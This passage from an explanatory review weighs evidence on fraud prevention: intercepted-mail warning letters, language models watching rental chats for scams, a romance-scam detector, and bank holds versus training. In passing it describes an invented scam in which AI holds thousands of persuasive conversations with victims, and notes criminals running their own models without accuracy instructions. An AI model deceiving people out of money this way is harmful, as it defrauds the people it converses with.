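All of this concerns what people said they would do with money they didn't have. The offers also used the techniques the lesson had described. Daniel never hurried the retired teacher or claimed to be an expert, so she could have remembered the whole lesson and still not connected it to him. A 2014 trial by Scheibe and colleagues, cited by Burke and colleagues, points to the same problem. Phone warnings made past fraud victims more resistant to a telephone scam two to four weeks later, particularly when the scam used the pitch they had been warned about.

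### Letters to people who had already paid

The best evidence on real losses comes from intercepted mail. American postal inspectors sometimes identify an address that scammers use to collect payments for fake lotteries and prizes. They hold the envelopes sent there and eventually return them to the senders with a sticker but no explanation. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes how researchers used the return addresses to find people who had just tried to pay a scammer.

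The researchers randomly assigned these households to receive one letter explaining the scam, that letter followed by five more mailings two weeks apart, or only the returned envelope. For the next four months, the inspectors recorded which households mailed money to a scammer again, so the trial measured actual behaviour rather than survey answers or hypothetical investments.

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign cut the share of households paying again by 5 percentage points (*p* = .029). *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) reports relative reductions of 22.4% for the repeated mailings and 8.6% for the single letter. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of households sent no mailings paid again, compared with about 17% of those sent all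 of them.

The single letter would have saved about 2 households in 100. If the three groups were about the same size, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The last mailing went out about ten weeks into the four months, so the trial can't show how long the effect lasts once the letters stop. It also missed scams by phone or online, and payments that the inspectors didn't intercept. The letters may have made some people stop giving to honest charities by post, which the researchers didn't count. Even so, this randomised trial found that a cheap warning changed what people did with their own money, among people who had already been fooled.

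### A model that watches the conversation

An AI system could read a conversation as it happens and warn the user. Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, tested five language models in this role for people looking for a home to rent online. They wrote 300 artificial chats between a renter and a contact, 240 of them scams and 60 honest. At up to five points in each chat, the model chose to let the renter continue, suggest a check, give a warning or tell the renter to stop. The last three counted as interventions, which were successes in scams and false alarms in honest chats.

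Most of these chats were scams, but most real rental enquiries presumably aren't. The last two columns of the table therefore show what the same error rates would produce in a hypothetical 10,000 chats, of which 100 are scams.

| Model | Scams caught | Honest chats interrupted | Scams missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 1.7% | 4 | 165 |
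| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 20.0% | 45 | 1,980 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0% | 1.7% | 50 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 31.7% | 76 | 3,135 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |

Claude did far better than the rest, but only 37% of its alarms would be about scams. For GPT-4o the figure would be about 3%, and people would soon learn to ignore its alarms. Llama interrupted honest chats more often than scams, so its warnings were worse than useless. Claude's false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in 60 honest chats. If the rate were 5%, the upper end of its interval, there would be 495 false alarms.

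How much a false alarm matters depends on what the model tells the user to do. Looking up the landlord's name takes a renter two minutes, but a renter who is told to stop could lose the flat. The false-alarm rates count both kinds together.

Qwen never interrupted anyone, so it raised no false alarms. None of the five models endorsed a harmful request, so all of them would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for bad advice.

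A guard can also warn for the wrong reason. In 60 of the chats, the contact had no control over the property, though he might be a real person with a real job. Claude intervened in 51 of these but correctly identified the problem the first time in only 16. The reason matters because the user needs to know what to check. A renter told to confirm that the agent is genuine may find that he is and then pay.

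The scammers in these chats followed a fixed script, whereas real scammers would respond to the renter's doubts. All five models have newer successors, which may well be better at guarding against scams. But no renter took part, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that people would listen to the models.

Adnan and colleagues built a detector for the kind of longer conversations, including romance scams, that ordinary content filters missed. It keeps a running summary of who the sender claims to be and what has happened. It first checks the conversation after three messages, then every five messages if it detects no threat and every two if it detects a serious one. It caught all 83 scams in a public collection of romance frauds and correctly classified 97.8% of a second set of 278 conversations. It made six mistakes on the second set, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed scams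 from false alarms.

People in the two surveys found the tool fairly easy to use, and their trust in AI scam detection and confidence in themselves rose. But there was no control group, and greater confidence doesn't show that anyone became better at avoiding scams. More trust helps only if the detector is accurate. A user who relies on it completely may stop noticing the scams it misses, and a false alarm about a real new friend could also do harm.

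### Training people or changing the systems around them

Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical protections than on training, and they recommend password managers and physical security keys. A password manager fills in a password only on the genuine website, so it won't fill one in on a copy of that site. Such protections work even when an employee is fooled, which is a large advantage if more than half of employees will be fooled within a year.

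Burke and colleagues are more optimistic about education, as are Langton and colleagues. Both groups studied fraud in which victims make the payment themselves because they believe in an investment or a lottery prize, which a password manager can't prevent. The disagreement is therefore partly about which crime to prevent. The case for technical protection is strong for stolen passwords, but preventing payments that victims make willingly requires someone to change the victim's mind or stop the payment against their wishes.

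A bank can show a warning before a transfer, hold the money for a day, or refuse to send it. Refusing works whatever the customer believes. Thomas Gan's bank saved him $200 by blocking a charge after he had been fooled. A delay helps only if the customer has second thoughts or talks to someone else in the meantime. It would probably not help the retired teacher, who would spend the day exchanging messages with Daniel.

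None of the trials above tested a warning from a bank. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* may be the nearest evidence. It found that people heeded audio warnings in mock phone scams, but hanging up on a stranger is easier than cancelling a payment to someone you trust. A bank could run a trial by showing a warning to a random half of the customers who make a certain kind of transfer. It should count both the scams stopped and the honest payments that customers abandoned or made late. If 1 in 1,000 of those transfers were a scam, a hold that caught every scam and 2% of honest payments would delay about 20 honest customers for each victim it protected.

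Most of the evidence for measures other than training is less direct than the evidence for training. Removing suspicious accounts prevented most of the fraud in the simulated social network, but the users were AI models. An identity check, such as calling the finance chief back on a known number, would presumably have stopped the Arup fraud, but that is only one case. The best evidence is for safeguards in the models. An instruction to use only accurate arguments made GPT-4o much less able to convince real people of conspiracy theories, though a criminal who runs his own model can omit the instruction.

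There is good evidence that training has small effects. Payment delays and identity checks might have large effects, but these trials didn't measure them, so the evidence doesn't show that training works better. Delays and checks do inconvenience honest customers every day, whereas training mostly takes a few minutes of their time.

The effects of the two approaches can also add up. In the invented scam described earlier, AI held ten thousand conversations for $1,000 and took $500 from each of ten victims, for a profit of $4,000. If warnings as good as the repeated mailings stopped 22.4% of the payments and a bank's delays stopped half of the rest, about four victims would still pay, and the scammer's profit would fall to about $940. If identity checks also made phone numbers and accounts harder to get, adding 10 cents to the cost of each conversation, the scam would lose about $60. The real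 effect could be smaller, because the people whom a letter persuades may be the same ones who would have changed their minds during a delay.
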